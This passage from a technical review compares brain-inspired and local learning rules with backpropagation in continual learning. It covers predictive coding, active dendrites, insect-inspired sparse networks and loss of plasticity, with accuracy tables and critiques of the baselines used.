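Replay produced this large gain, but the benchmark has no backpropagation network that replays the same generated images. Such a network would probably have gained about as much, because the two rules reached almost identical accuracy on ordinary MNIST training (90.0% and 89.8%). The review attributes the gain to replay rather than locality, but its summary table still describes the local system as surpassing backpropagation in class-incremental learning, based on a comparison with EWC and synaptic intelligence.

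The generators also prevented much of the forgetting. Each class had its own generator, so learning later classes could not overwrite it. Accuracy was 76.1% with one principal component per class and 88.1% with 64. The generators store class statistics much like those Prabhu and colleagues used directly for classification. Using decorrelated class means, Prabhu and colleagues reached 88.0% on MNIST pixels without replay or hidden layers, although they used the full training set and the benchmark used a sample of it.

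*Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* reports its failures more openly than most papers. On CIFAR-10, the replay system reached 37.0% accuracy, close to the 39.6% that the same network reached when trained on all classes together. Replay preserved most of what the network could learn, but the network could learn very little from raw pixels.

Extra depth reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST training from 84.0% with one hidden layer to 74.4% with eight. In a ten-layer network, the errors near the input were about a millionth the size of those near the output, so the early layers barely learned. Gradually adding layers raised an eight-layer network's accuracy from 61.2% to 84.5%, but the errors stayed unbalanced across layers.

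Training needed about five times as many operations as backpropagation and took 7.5 times as long on an ordinary processor. The paper projects large energy savings on hardware that computes where it stores its weights, but does not measure those savings.

Much of the extra computation may have been unnecessary. With one hidden layer, one settling step gave 84.9% and 25 steps gave 85.0%. After one step from the forward pass, the hidden error equals the backpropagation error multiplied by the settling rate, here 0.2, so the one-step version is almost the same as backpropagation with a hidden learning rate one fifth as large.

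Measuring retention inside a network can also hide forgetting. In *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, Li and Choa (2026) trained a small network to link one input with outputs 8 and 9, then another input with outputs 5 and 6. During the second phase, the average weights into outputs 8 and 9 fell by more than they had changed in the first. The feedback weights kept a trace of the first association, which Li and Choa count as learning without forgetting, but training on the second suppressed the old answer at the output. This trace might help the network relearn the first association, but keeping a trace is different from still being able to give the answer.

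### Adding a circuit that selects the task

The Sequential Neural Coding Network (S-NCN) combines predictive coding with a second circuit modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions involved in selecting actions. In *Lifelong Neural Predictive Coding*, Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2022) trained the main circuit to predict both an image and its label. Its activity settles over about ten steps. The feedback weights learn by a Hebbian rule, so they don't need to be copied from the forward weights.

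The second circuit tracks a running average of the label error. If that average jumps by more than two standard deviations, the circuit treats the data as a new task and creates a new context vector. This vector determines which units in the main circuit can stay active. In the most successful version, it switches off every unit outside a small group assigned to the task.

Ororbia and colleagues tested versions with and without this gating on sequences of six tasks made from handwritten digits, clothing and sketches. The sequences differed in how similar neighbouring tasks were in colour and in whether every task had five classes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. HAT is a backpropagation method that learns a separate mask over the units for each task.

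| Method | Similar neighbours, equal classes | Similar neighbours, unequal classes | Dissimilar neighbours, equal classes | Dissimilar neighbours, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 24.1 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| EWC | 28.0 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| HAT | 55.0 | 49.2 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| S-NCN without gating | 42.1 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| S-NCN with on-off gating | 71.6 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 66.7 |

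Without gating, the S-NCN was on average 12 points more accurate than plain backpropagation. Gating added another 33 points, about three quarters of the total advantage. The first 12 points can't all be credited to the learning rule either, because the ungated network also learned to generate images, settled before each update and scaled its weight changes to keep them stable.

Ororbia and colleagues also attribute the network's resistance to forgetting to the interaction between the two circuits, and note that an earlier predictive coding model without a task selector still forgot. In preliminary tests, replacing the learned feedback with fixed random feedback lowered performance by only a few points. Making activity sparser with rectifier units gave almost no improvement without the selector.

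We can also calculate how well each network first learned the tasks from its accuracy and forgetting scores. In the first sequence, plain backpropagation averaged about 87% accuracy just after learning each task, the ungated S-NCN about 76% and the gated one about 74%. The gated network learned each task less well than backpropagation, but it then lost only 3 points per earlier task, while backpropagation lost 76. In the last sequence, the ungated S-NCN forgot less than backpropagation but ended with slightly lower accuracy.

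HAT is the most useful baseline because it also limits which units each task can use. It beat the ungated S-NCN in every sequence, so gating with backpropagation did better than predictive coding without gating. The gated S-NCN beat HAT by 10 to 22 points, but the two systems choose and use their masks differently. Ororbia and colleagues could have separated the effect of the learning rule from that of the gating by connecting their task selector to an ordinary backpropagation network.

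Unequal tuning is a less likely explanation, because the baselines were tuned over learning rates, optimisers, widths and depths. Most ended up with three layers of about 500 units, like the S-NCN.

On Split MNIST, the gated S-NCN scored 98.1%, compared with 96.0% for the best baseline with shared outputs. Van de Ven and colleagues reached 98.2% by training on all the digits at once. The S-NCN's high score suggests that its task selector had solved the hardest part of the class-incremental problem, which is telling apart digits from different pairs. The selector works without task identities, but it relies on examples arriving in long, labelled blocks to detect a new task. Very short tasks can end before it has gathered enough data.

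### A sparse memory against a transformer

The Cognitive Memory Primitive (CMP), the byte-prediction system that Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula tested in 2026, shares very little with its baseline. It represents each pair of bytes by multiplying two fixed random vectors and keeping 64 of the 1,024 results. It stores these codes in a short-term and a long-term memory and combines successive pairs into coarser codes. One output layer adds up the evidence from all these parts and from a table indexed by the current byte.

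The output weights also learn more slowly as domains accumulate. After each domain, CMP measures how far every weight matrix has moved on average and adds this to a running total I. It then multiplies later changes to that matrix by

1/(1 + λI), with λ = 5.

If the weights in a matrix have moved by an average of 0.1, the matrix learns at two thirds of its original speed. Every weight in the matrix slows down equally, whether or not it matters for an earlier domain, so the mechanism is closer to a falling learning rate than to EWC. A transformer could also use a falling learning rate.

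Atmuri and colleagues compared CMP with a transformer of about 6.5 million parameters on five domains: Wikipedia, source code, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and news. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 8. By the end, performance on earlier domains had worsened by an average of 0.15 bits per byte for CMP and 2.25 for the transformer with online EWC.

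That ratio is for the most favourable of three domain orders. With less training data, CMP's forgetting ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 depending on the order, and even the highest figure is a fifth of the transformer's. Three runs on the full sequence of 15 domains averaged 0.24. One of those runs has the same score, 0.2353, as the five-domain test in the original order, so one of the two figures may be mislabelled. The paper reports neither a penalty strength for EWC nor a search for one, although EWC can depend heavily on that setting.

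CMP had learned much less than the transformer. It needed 3.1 to 3.27 bits per byte on a single domain, which Atmuri and colleagues describe as far behind a properly trained transformer of the same size. But it had learned something that it could forget, since it beat a simple table of byte pairs on all 15 domains, by 0.41 to 1.22 bits.

CMP's retention may still have been useful. Its single-domain score plus 0.15 bits of forgetting comes to at most about 3.4 bits per byte. The transformer lost 2.25, so it would have had to start below about 1.2 to do better on old domains. That is unlikely for such a small model, so CMP probably ended up ahead on the older domains despite learning each one less well.

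The kind of knowledge CMP learned may explain much of this. Common letter pairs in Shakespeare are also common in the Bible and the news, so training on one English text reinforces what a simple model learned from another. Source code shares fewer of these patterns, and it was the domain CMP retained worst. A transformer can learn more that is specific to each domain, so it can also forget more when it trains on a new one.

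The learning rule is one of the smaller differences between the two systems, since backpropagation would update CMP's output layer in the same way. Unlike CMP, the transformer trained all its layers and had no automatic slowing of learning. Atmuri and colleagues would come closer to testing the rule if they froze the transformer's lower layers, slowed learning in its output layer as CMP does, and stopped training on each domain once the transformer reached CMP's accuracy.

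Their test on handwritten digits suggests that the slowing mechanism isn't always necessary. They turned each image into a sequence of bytes and trained CMP on the five pairs of digits in order. Performance on earlier digits improved by 0.021 bits per byte both with and without the mechanism. They call this a null result. The test measured byte prediction, so it doesn't show whether CMP could still tell the digits apart.

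## Brain-inspired parts in networks trained by backpropagation

Most brain-inspired continual learners combine a local learning rule with some unusual part, such as a fixed sparse layer or a circuit that selects the task. To find out which of the two reduces forgetting, researchers can add the part to an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. If that network then forgets less, the local rule was not necessary for the benefit.

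A full porting test has two steps. The first adds the brain-inspired part to an ordinary network, which shows what the part contributes under backpropagation. The second keeps the part in place and replaces backpropagation with the local rule, which shows what the rule contributes. If the port leaves out something important, the test can make the rule look better than it is. A port can also fail because of a setting unrelated to credit assignment, such as the optimiser.

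### An insect-inspired network and its port

Madireddy, Yanguas-Gil and Balaprakash (2023), in *Improving Performance in Continual Learning Tasks Using Bio-Inspired Architectures*, ported parts of their own model. Like the FlyModel, it has a fixed random expansion followed by a single layer that learns. A hidden unit is active only if its input exceeds the layer's average by enough:

h = ReLU(W₀x − μ − kσ).

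Here W₀ is the fixed sparse matrix, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of W₀x, and k sets the cutoff. The outputs are tanh(ReLU(Wh)), one for each class, and training changes only W.

The label reaches the learning layer as a modulatory signal m, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In an insect, a third neuron acting on the synapse could deliver such a signal. Madireddy and colleagues tried four rules. Two were Hebbian rules multiplied by m. A third used the error at the output y:

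ΔW = η(m − y)hᵀ.

The "inelastic" rule makes the same change, but only to weights that are close enough to the layer's average weight. If the average is 0.1 and the permitted distance is 0.5, a weight that rises above 0.6 stops changing. It can change again if the average moves to within 0.5 of it.

On ordinary MNIST training, the simple Hebbian rule reached 31.2% accuracy and Oja's rule 77.6%, while the error rule reached 96.2% and the inelastic rule 96.4%. The error and inelastic rules are very close to gradient descent on a squared error, but they leave out the slope of the activation function. That slope is zero for a silent output, so leaving it out lets a silent output for the correct class still learn.

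On class-incremental Split MNIST, the inelastic rule reached 77.3% without storing any images, compared with about 20% for EWC and synaptic intelligence. DER++, a replay method with 500 stored images, reached 92.2%. The model scored 52.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 52.0% and 16.1% for the best baselines.

These baselines are weaker than they look. Prabhu and colleagues tested simple methods that beat the insect-inspired model on all three datasets, using averages of raw pixels on MNIST and random features on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The insect-inspired model lost on CIFAR even though its inputs there came from a large network pretrained on ImageNet.

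The settings mattered at least as much as the rule. With settings chosen for ordinary training, both the error rule and the inelastic rule scored 21 to 22% on class-incremental Split MNIST. The 77.3% came from an automated search that optimised the model for class-incremental learning itself. The 25.6% on CIFAR-100 comes from a fairer test, because Madireddy and colleagues reused the Split MNIST settings unchanged.

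The ported model is an ordinary backpropagation network with the fixed sparse projection, the bounded activations and the activation threshold. It uses a modified squared-error loss instead of the local rule and limits the size of the weights after each step. With these changes, accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST rose from 19.68% to 41.10% for plain fine-tuning and from 82.98% to 86.06% for ER-ACE, a replay method.

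Backpropagation with these parts therefore recovered 21 of the 58 points by which the original model beat plain fine-tuning. The other 36 points may have causes other than local learning. The list of ported parts omits the inelastic rule's freezing of weights, although an ordinary optimiser could freeze weights too. The original also benefited from the search for class-incremental settings, and it lacked the slope term. To isolate the effect of the local rule, Madireddy and colleagues would have had to add the freezing to the port and tune both versions equally.

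The port also changed several things at once. Most continual learning methods use cross-entropy, so the switch to squared error, rather than the insect-inspired parts, could explain some of the gain. Madireddy and colleagues call the results preliminary. The gain for ER-ACE was small, and the improved version still trailed ordinary DER++ by 6 points.

### Active dendrites and the context signal

Backpropagation can also train a brain-inspired architecture from the start. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, modelled the pyramidal cells of the cortex, whose distant dendrites can make a cell more likely to fire without driving it directly. Each artificial unit has ordinary weights w for its input x and several dendritic segments, with weights uⱼ, for a separate context vector c. Its output is

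(w · x + b) × σ(uⱼ · c),

where j is the segment with the strongest response, positive or negative, and σ squeezes that response to between 0 and 1. Suppose the ordinary input adds up to 2. If the strongest segment responds with 3, the unit's output is 1.91. In another context, the strongest response may be −4, which cuts the output to 0.04. Only the 5% of units with the highest outputs stay active, so the second context effectively removes this unit from the network.

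The network was tested for continual learning on Permuted MNIST, with the same ten outputs for every task. When it received task labels during training, its accuracy was 94.6% after 10 tasks and 81.4% after 100. When it had to detect new tasks from changes in the images, its accuracy was 94.3% and 76.9%. Adding synaptic intelligence and training for longer raised accuracy with task labels to 97.2% and 91.6%.

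The context vector for a task is the average of its training images. At test time, the network compares each image with all the stored averages and uses the nearest one. This works very well on Permuted MNIST because each average shows where the scrambling has moved the pixels that usually contain ink, so choosing the nearest average amounts to identifying the task. The ordinary networks in the comparison received only the image.

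After training, the dendrites no longer need to compute anything. Each task has only one context vector, so each unit's dendritic response is a fixed number for that task. Iyer and colleagues point out that a small table of these numbers could replace the dendritic weights, which make up most of the network's 324 million weights at 100 tasks. In effect, the dendrites learn a soft mask over the units for each task.

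A simpler mask may do nearly as well as active dendrites. Context-dependent gating (XdG) gives each task a fixed subset of units and learns no masks. Active dendrites did better than XdG alone on long task sequences, but slightly worse when both methods used synaptic intelligence. XdG was given the task identity at test time, but on Permuted MNIST it too could probably have inferred the task from the nearest average image.

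*A Study of Biologically Plausible Neural Network* (Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) tested the sparsity and the dendrites separately. The table gives final accuracies in per cent. In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits by another 8 degrees.

| Network | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Permuted MNIST, 20 tasks | Rotated MNIST, 20 tasks | Split MNIST, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | 65.2 | 51.9 | 19.8 |
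| Sparse activity | 87.0 | 72.2 | 48.0 | 19.9 |
| Sparse activity and dendrites with context | 94.4 | 91.7 | 48.2 | 20.0 |

With 20 permuted tasks, the dendrites and their context add almost 20 points to what sparsity achieves. On the other two tests they add practically nothing. Average images don't distinguish neighbouring tasks well when the tasks differ by a slight rotation, and separate groups of units also prevent the network from reusing what it learned on similar tasks. Sparse activity alone caused the same drop on Rotated MNIST, so the dendrites seem to have made no difference there, although Sarfraz and colleagues cite the drop as evidence that the context signal suits this test badly.

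Bricken and colleagues also found that active dendrites transferred poorly to class-incremental learning, even on Split MNIST. So the advantage on Permuted MNIST depends heavily on a context signal that happens to reveal the task. A baseline that selected one of several small networks by finding the nearest average image would show how much the dendrites add beyond that signal.

Iyer and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in a second experiment, where a simulated robot arm learned ten tasks. The ordinary network received the task's identity as an extra input and had about half a million more weights than the network with dendrites. The dendritic network succeeded 87.5% of the time and the ordinary one 76.6%, so the way a network uses its context can matter too. But only the dendritic network had sparse activity and connections. The experiment also did not test forgetting, because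 the robot practised all ten tasks together. A version with one dendritic segment per unit still succeeded 85.6% of the time, so having several dendrites on each unit, the most distinctively biological part of the design, added only about 2 percentage points.

### Adding Hebbian updates, consolidation and replay

Sarfraz and colleagues later combined active dendrites with several other mechanisms in a network called Bio-ANN. About 90% of its units can only excite other units and the rest can only inhibit them, just as a biological neuron generally does one or the other. A form of dropout makes the units that were most active in earlier tasks less likely to be used for new ones. Synaptic intelligence limits changes to important weights, and the network replays examples from a store of 500. It is also trained to reproduce the outputs it gave for those examples when they were stored.

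Backpropagation trains Bio-ANN, but after each step a Hebbian update strengthens the link between the current context and the winning dendritic segment:

u ← u + ηd(c − du), with d = u · c.

This is Oja's rule applied to a segment's weights u. Sarfraz and colleagues then added most of the other mechanisms to a standard network with sparse activity. Of the studies in this group, theirs is the most complete test of whether such mechanisms carry over to a standard network. The table gives accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST.

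| Mechanism added | Dendrites, separate excitation and inhibition (%) | Standard network with sparse activity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Hebbian update | 19.9 | No dendrites to update |
| Dropout that separates tasks | 38.5 | 24.3 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 27.3 | 20.2 |
| Replay of stored examples | 86.9 | 81.4 |
| All available mechanisms | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Replay accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With all the mechanisms added, the biological architecture leads by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Its lead is somewhat larger on 20 rotated tasks (91.3% against 88.6%) and 20 permuted tasks (96.5% against 95.4%). Sarfraz and colleagues take the standard network's lower scores as support for combining these mechanisms with a biological architecture. They do support it, but the extra benefit is small compared with what the mechanisms achieve in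 a standard network.

The Hebbian update is the only biological learning rule in the system. Without replay, it changed accuracy by less than half a point on every test. When it was added to a network with replay, it raised accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.5 points on four tests, including 1.4 points on a grey version of CIFAR-10. Its learning rate was at most a hundred-thousandth of the rate for backpropagation, and credit assignment never depended on it. The experiment therefore shows that a little Hebbian learning may help backpropagation, but it doesn't show that Hebbian learning can replace backpropagation.

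Dendrites could also protect memories by controlling which synapses learn. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) reports a modelling study in which inhibiting particular dendrites lets overlapping groups of neurons form across brain areas without erasing existing memories. SyNergy (2026), a neuroscience research cluster in Munich, describes what appears to be the same model, in which spiking neurons have several dendritic branches and context-dependent inhibition determines which branches can learn.

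The model is about whether known properties of neurons could explain how a brain protects its memories, not whether they reduce forgetting more than the same gating would under backpropagation. The Transmitter's summary doesn't mention a matched baseline for that comparison. Based on the tests of active dendrites, two controls would be useful. One would give an ordinary network the same context, and the other would use the same inhibition to block weight changes in a network trained by backpropagation.

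### A sparse memory that depends on its optimiser

Bricken and colleagues, whose rerun of the FlyModel was described earlier, also built a competing network that learns by backpropagation. Their network is based on sparse distributed memory, a theory in which each pattern is stored across a small group of neurons that respond to it. Only the 10 most strongly excited of its 10,000 hidden units stay active. Unlike the FlyModel, this network trains its hidden layer as well as its output layer.

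Several constraints stop a few units from winning every competition. The units have no adjustable bias, and their weight vectors all have the same length. Training begins with every unit active and gradually reduces the number of active units, so that all of them learn something useful before the competition starts. This imitates young neurons, which the chemical GABA first excites and later inhibits.

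In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison on frozen features, this network reached 71%, 50 points above an ordinary network and 11 below the FlyModel. With 1,000 hidden units, the best version tied with the FlyModel. The FlyModel's lead at the larger size could come from its learning rule, but also from its fixed first layer, sparse connections or single pass through the data. Adding EWC raised the backpropagation network to 86%, the best continual learning result and 7 points below training on all the classes together.

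The choice of optimiser could have hidden all of this. With 1,000 hidden units, 10 of them active, Bricken and colleagues obtained these results:

| Optimiser | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 54 |
| Adam | 23 |
| RMSProp | 20 |

Plain gradient descent does not change a silent unit's weights, but an optimiser with momentum keeps a running average of past gradients and so continues to change them after the unit falls silent. With a momentum of 0.9, each of these later steps is 0.9 times the previous one, so together they add up to nine times the last step taken while the unit was active.

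Adam and RMSProp can do further damage when a unit becomes active again. They divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, which shrinks while the unit is inactive, so the first new steps can be very large. Bricken and colleagues call this problem "stale momentum".

The 40-point gap between plain gradient descent and Adam is larger than many of the advantages reported for biological rules. An experimenter who trained a ported sparse component with Adam, a common default, would probably conclude that the component needed its local rule. For any given weights, backpropagation computes the same gradient under all four optimisers, which differ only in how they turn gradients into weight changes.

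However, the design works only when its inputs stay fixed. Bricken and colleagues also tried the harder problem of learning the features, by training the sparse layers together with an image network. Many units then stopped responding to any input, and the system failed to learn continually.

### The fly's circuit as an extra layer

In *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Zou, Zang and Ji (2025) turned the fly's circuit into a module for ordinary machine-learning systems. The module takes 768 features from a frozen vision transformer, expands them to 30,000 units through fixed sparse connections, and silences all but the most active units. A trainable output layer then learns the classes by gradient descent, with or without a penalty on changing important weights.

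The baseline was the same system without the expansion module, so both versions used the same kind of learning rule. With plain gradient descent, the module raised class-incremental accuracy by 22 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 25 on the bird images of CUB and 7 on VTAB, a varied collection of images. With the synaptic intelligence penalty, the gains were 8, 15 and 5 points. These smaller gains are consistent with the module and the penalty partly protecting the same memories.

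This is good evidence that part of the fly's circuit can reduce forgetting without the fly's learning rule, but it is less clear which feature is responsible. On CIFAR-100, the expansion increases the number of trainable output weights from 76,800 to 3 million. In simulations with artificial odours, Zou and colleagues found that a larger expansion helped up to about 40 times the input size, and that activity could be too sparse or too dense. Testing a dense expansion of the same width on the image datasets would have helped to separate the effect of size from that of sparsity.

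The gains were also measured against baselines whose output layers forget easily. These baselines had neither the output masking that Thede and colleagues used nor classification by class means, so the experiment does not show whether the module adds anything to these simpler remedies.

### When a network stops learning

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network in continual learning can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a sequence of 2,000 tasks. *Nature* published a version of the work the same year.

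For each task, Dohare and colleagues trained the network to tell two classes of ImageNet photographs apart, never repeating a pair. They trained it on 1,200 images for 250 passes, then tested it on 200 new ones. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. They reset the output weights to zero before each task, so interference from old outputs cannot explain the drop. They ran the sequence 30 times for each learning rate, and one of the researchers reproduced the result independently.

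The decline appeared across many architectures, optimisers and activation functions. Small learning rates postponed it, and accuracy often rose over the first few tasks before falling. Dropout and Adam made the decline considerably worse. Penalising large weights helped a lot, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights.

Dohare and colleagues trace the problem to something backpropagation normally does only once. Training starts from small random weights, which give the hidden units a variety of responses, and from then on only follows the gradient. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying new random weights. It tracks a utility score for each hidden unit,

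u ← λu + (1 − λ)|h| Σₖ|wₖ|,

where h is the unit's activity, the wₖ are its outgoing weights and λ controls how slowly the score changes. A unit with activity 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1 contributes 1.5 to its score before averaging. One with activity 0.1 and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 contributes 0.03. After each example, the algorithm re-initialises a small fraction of the units with low scores and trains the rest as usual.

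With this change, networks appeared to keep their ability to learn indefinitely. Loss of plasticity is a weakness of standard training over long periods, but the fix does not change credit assignment. A biological rule that learned better than plain backpropagation after thousands of tasks would also have to beat this version, or at least a network with a well-tuned penalty on large weights.

Keeping a network able to learn does not necessarily help it remember. A unit that matters only for an old task may be inactive during the current one, so its score would fall and the algorithm might erase it. Dohare and colleagues measured accuracy on each new task, not on earlier ones, and they treat forgetting as a separate problem.

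Zou and colleagues later found that forgetting is the main problem over short sequences of tasks, and loss of plasticity over long ones. In their class-incremental tests, which had at most ten tasks, two methods for preserving plasticity did no better than plain gradient descent. Those methods worked best with their strengths set close to zero, and stronger settings increased forgetting. But in a stream of 100 tasks made from scrambled digits or scrambled labels, plain gradient descent, EWC and synaptic intelligence all lost much of their ability to learn. The fly module reduced that loss, again in networks trained by backpropagation.

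Most comparisons of biological rules with backpropagation use two to twenty tasks, so loss of plasticity probably explains few of their results, though it could matter more in comparisons with more tasks. Local rules might also lose plasticity because, like backpropagation, they usually start from random weights and gradually replace them with learned ones.

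## Accuracy on harder image tasks with the architecture held fixed

Most of the experiments in which a biological rule reduced forgetting used shallow networks, several of which learned only in the output layer. Reduced forgetting is of limited use if the rule cannot train a deep network, because people who need accuracy will choose another method and add replay to it. Low accuracy also makes low forgetting harder to interpret. So it matters how well each rule performs compared with backpropagation when both train the same network on tasks that need several layers of learned features.

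Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019) point out in *Biologically plausible deep learning* that papers on biologically plausible rules typically count about 98% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits as a success. That accuracy does not require trained hidden layers, since Prabhu and colleagues reached 98.3% with random features and no hidden-layer training.

### A controlled test on three datasets

The first large test on harder image tasks was *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018). It compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, several versions of difference target propagation, and direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through random weights. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

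Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Biological neurons have no known way to keep their weights identical, so Bartunov and colleagues mostly used locally connected networks, in which each unit still sees only a small patch of the image but has its own weights.

They chose the architectures by hand to suit difference target propagation, so the choice of network favoured target propagation, if anything. They then tried 60 random combinations of settings for each rule on each network and reported the rule's best result within 500 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, using the better result where they tried two training schedules.

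| Rule | MNIST, locally connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, locally connected | ImageNet, locally connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8 | 58.7 | 67.6 | 28.6 |
| Feedback alignment | 98.7 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 6.9 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 98.0 | 52.2 | 55.6 | Needed too much memory |
| Difference target propagation | 98.5 | 57.7 | 60.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, without any backpropagation | 98.1 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 0.7 |

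In the locally connected networks, feedback alignment nearly matches backpropagation on MNIST, trailing by 0.1 points, but it trails by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

The two CIFAR-10 columns show that a poor architecture can also hide differences between learning rules. In the fully connected network, feedback alignment was less than a point behind backpropagation. The better, locally connected network raised backpropagation's accuracy by 9 points, but feedback alignment's by less than 5 and difference target propagation's by only 3. Overfitting does not explain the wider gap, because both alternatives also did worse on the training data. In the locally connected network, backpropagation misclassified under 1% of its training images, feedback alignment 17% and difference target propagation 29%. This suggests that the alternatives gave the hidden layers poor learning signals.

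Difference target propagation, in the last row, originally used a gradient from backpropagation to set the target for the last hidden layer. When Bartunov and colleagues removed that step, accuracy on fully connected CIFAR-10 fell by 12 points, so some of the earlier success of target propagation evidently depended on a small amount of backpropagation. They suspected that the labels carry too little information. With ten classes there are only ten possible output targets, so the learned inverse can send back only ten different signals to a layer of 1,000 units. When they added 512 extra outputs carrying random features of that layer, accuracy recovered from 45.7% to 54.6%.

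The ImageNet results are the least certain. Backpropagation reached only 28.6% accuracy, and 36.1% in a convolutional network, so the methods were compared at accuracies far below those of good ImageNet models. The hyperparameter search was also less thorough, because only the best of the 60 configurations continued after ten epochs. Target propagation was the most sensitive to its settings and had more of them to tune. Bartunov and colleagues call their results "largely negative" but think it is too early to conclude that target propagation cannot work on ImageNet.

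### Better feedback weights

Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied within months in *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018). They tested sign symmetry, the variant described earlier, and it came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout, Wilson and colleagues let the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones and nearly equalled backpropagation on the same dataset. Feedback alignment therefore failed on ImageNet mostly because its feedback weights were random, and a separate feedback path is not a serious handicap in itself.

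A biological network would still need a way to find the right feedback weights. One proposal relies on the fact that a real neuron either fires or does not. A neuron can estimate its causal effect by comparing what happens downstream when it barely fires with what happens when it barely fails to fire. Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, trained feedback weights this way and outperformed feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets.

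Spike-based alignment learning, which Gierlich, Petrovici and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, uses the order of spikes instead. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B strongly, while B excites A only weakly. Random noise makes each fire occasionally. A's random spikes will often trigger B, but B's will seldom trigger A, so "A then B" occurs more often than "B then A". Each synapse can detect this imbalance from the spikes of the two neurons it joins, without information about the other synapse's strength. To correct the asymmetry in strength, the rule combines Hebbian changes with anti-Hebbian ones, which weaken a connection between neurons that fire together.

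According to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), the method did much better at image recognition than networks that cannot correct the asymmetry, but backpropagation was still the most accurate. Petrovici says there that the method is intended for brain-like hardware, where moving information over long distances takes time and energy, and not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers. EBRAINS, a European research programme that supports two of the authors, adds in *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* that the method tolerates the small differences between components that such hardware always has.

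All these methods still assume a correctly wired feedback path, in which each feedback neuron has a partner in the forward path and only the connection strengths have to be learned. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) object to this assumption in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, which appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. (Co-authors Liao and Poggio also worked on the 2018 sign-symmetry paper.) Their network has a forward stream and a feedback stream. Between neighbouring layers, connections run up the first stream, down the second, and across in both directions. All of them start random and change by the same kind of local rule, in which a synapse responds to its own activity and to that of other synapses on the same neuron. The partnerships between the streams form during learning, and the streams can have different numbers of neurons.

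The design assumes that the two streams exist and that each can modulate the other but not drive it. Liao and colleagues argue that any stable perceptual system needs roughly this separation. If the streams could drive each other, activity might circulate and grow without limit.

They prove that, up to an error they can measure, the network follows a general form of gradient descent:

ΔW ≈ −H∇L.

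Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the gradient ∇L by a single learning rate. Here the multiplier is a matrix H, which emerges during learning and becomes positive semidefinite. Once it does, a small enough update does not increase the loss, apart from the approximation error. But the network may still not learn everything it would with backpropagation. If H were a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, the second weight would never change, even though H would be positive semidefinite.

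Liao and colleagues report "backpropagation-level performance" and describe their results on challenging datasets such as CIFAR-10 as competitive. But their forward stream is a standard fully connected network, and in 2018 feedback alignment with random weights also came within a percentage point of backpropagation on CIFAR-10 in such a network. A locally connected network or ImageNet would be a more revealing test. Liao and colleagues would probably consider accuracy less important, though. Michalowski (2026) explains in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* that they want neuroscientists to judge a model by how much of itself it can organise, including the machinery that adjusts its connections.

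Methods of this family generally become more accurate as their feedback gets closer to backpropagation's, which leaves less reason to expect them to forget a different amount than backpropagation does in continual learning. The near-zero average differences in Daram and Kudithipudi's tests fit this.

### Predictive coding in deeper networks

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of predictive coding with backpropagation on the same architectures. The best versions did about as well as backpropagation in fairly shallow convolutional networks. As the networks got deeper, predictive coding's accuracy fell while backpropagation's rose.

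Innocenti's thesis describes a way of scaling the weights that lets predictive coding train networks of more than 100 layers with little tuning. This makes training more stable, but the tasks were simple enough for much shallower networks to solve. No one has yet shown that predictive coding benefits as much from depth as backpropagation does on harder tasks such as ImageNet.

### A Hebbian network that tied with backpropagation

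Hebbian rules have improved considerably on CIFAR-10, mostly by making units compete, because units otherwise tend to learn the same few features. Nimmo and Mondragón (2025) tested many forms of competition in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their best-known result, a Hebbian network and the same network trained end to end by backpropagation both reached 75.2% accuracy.

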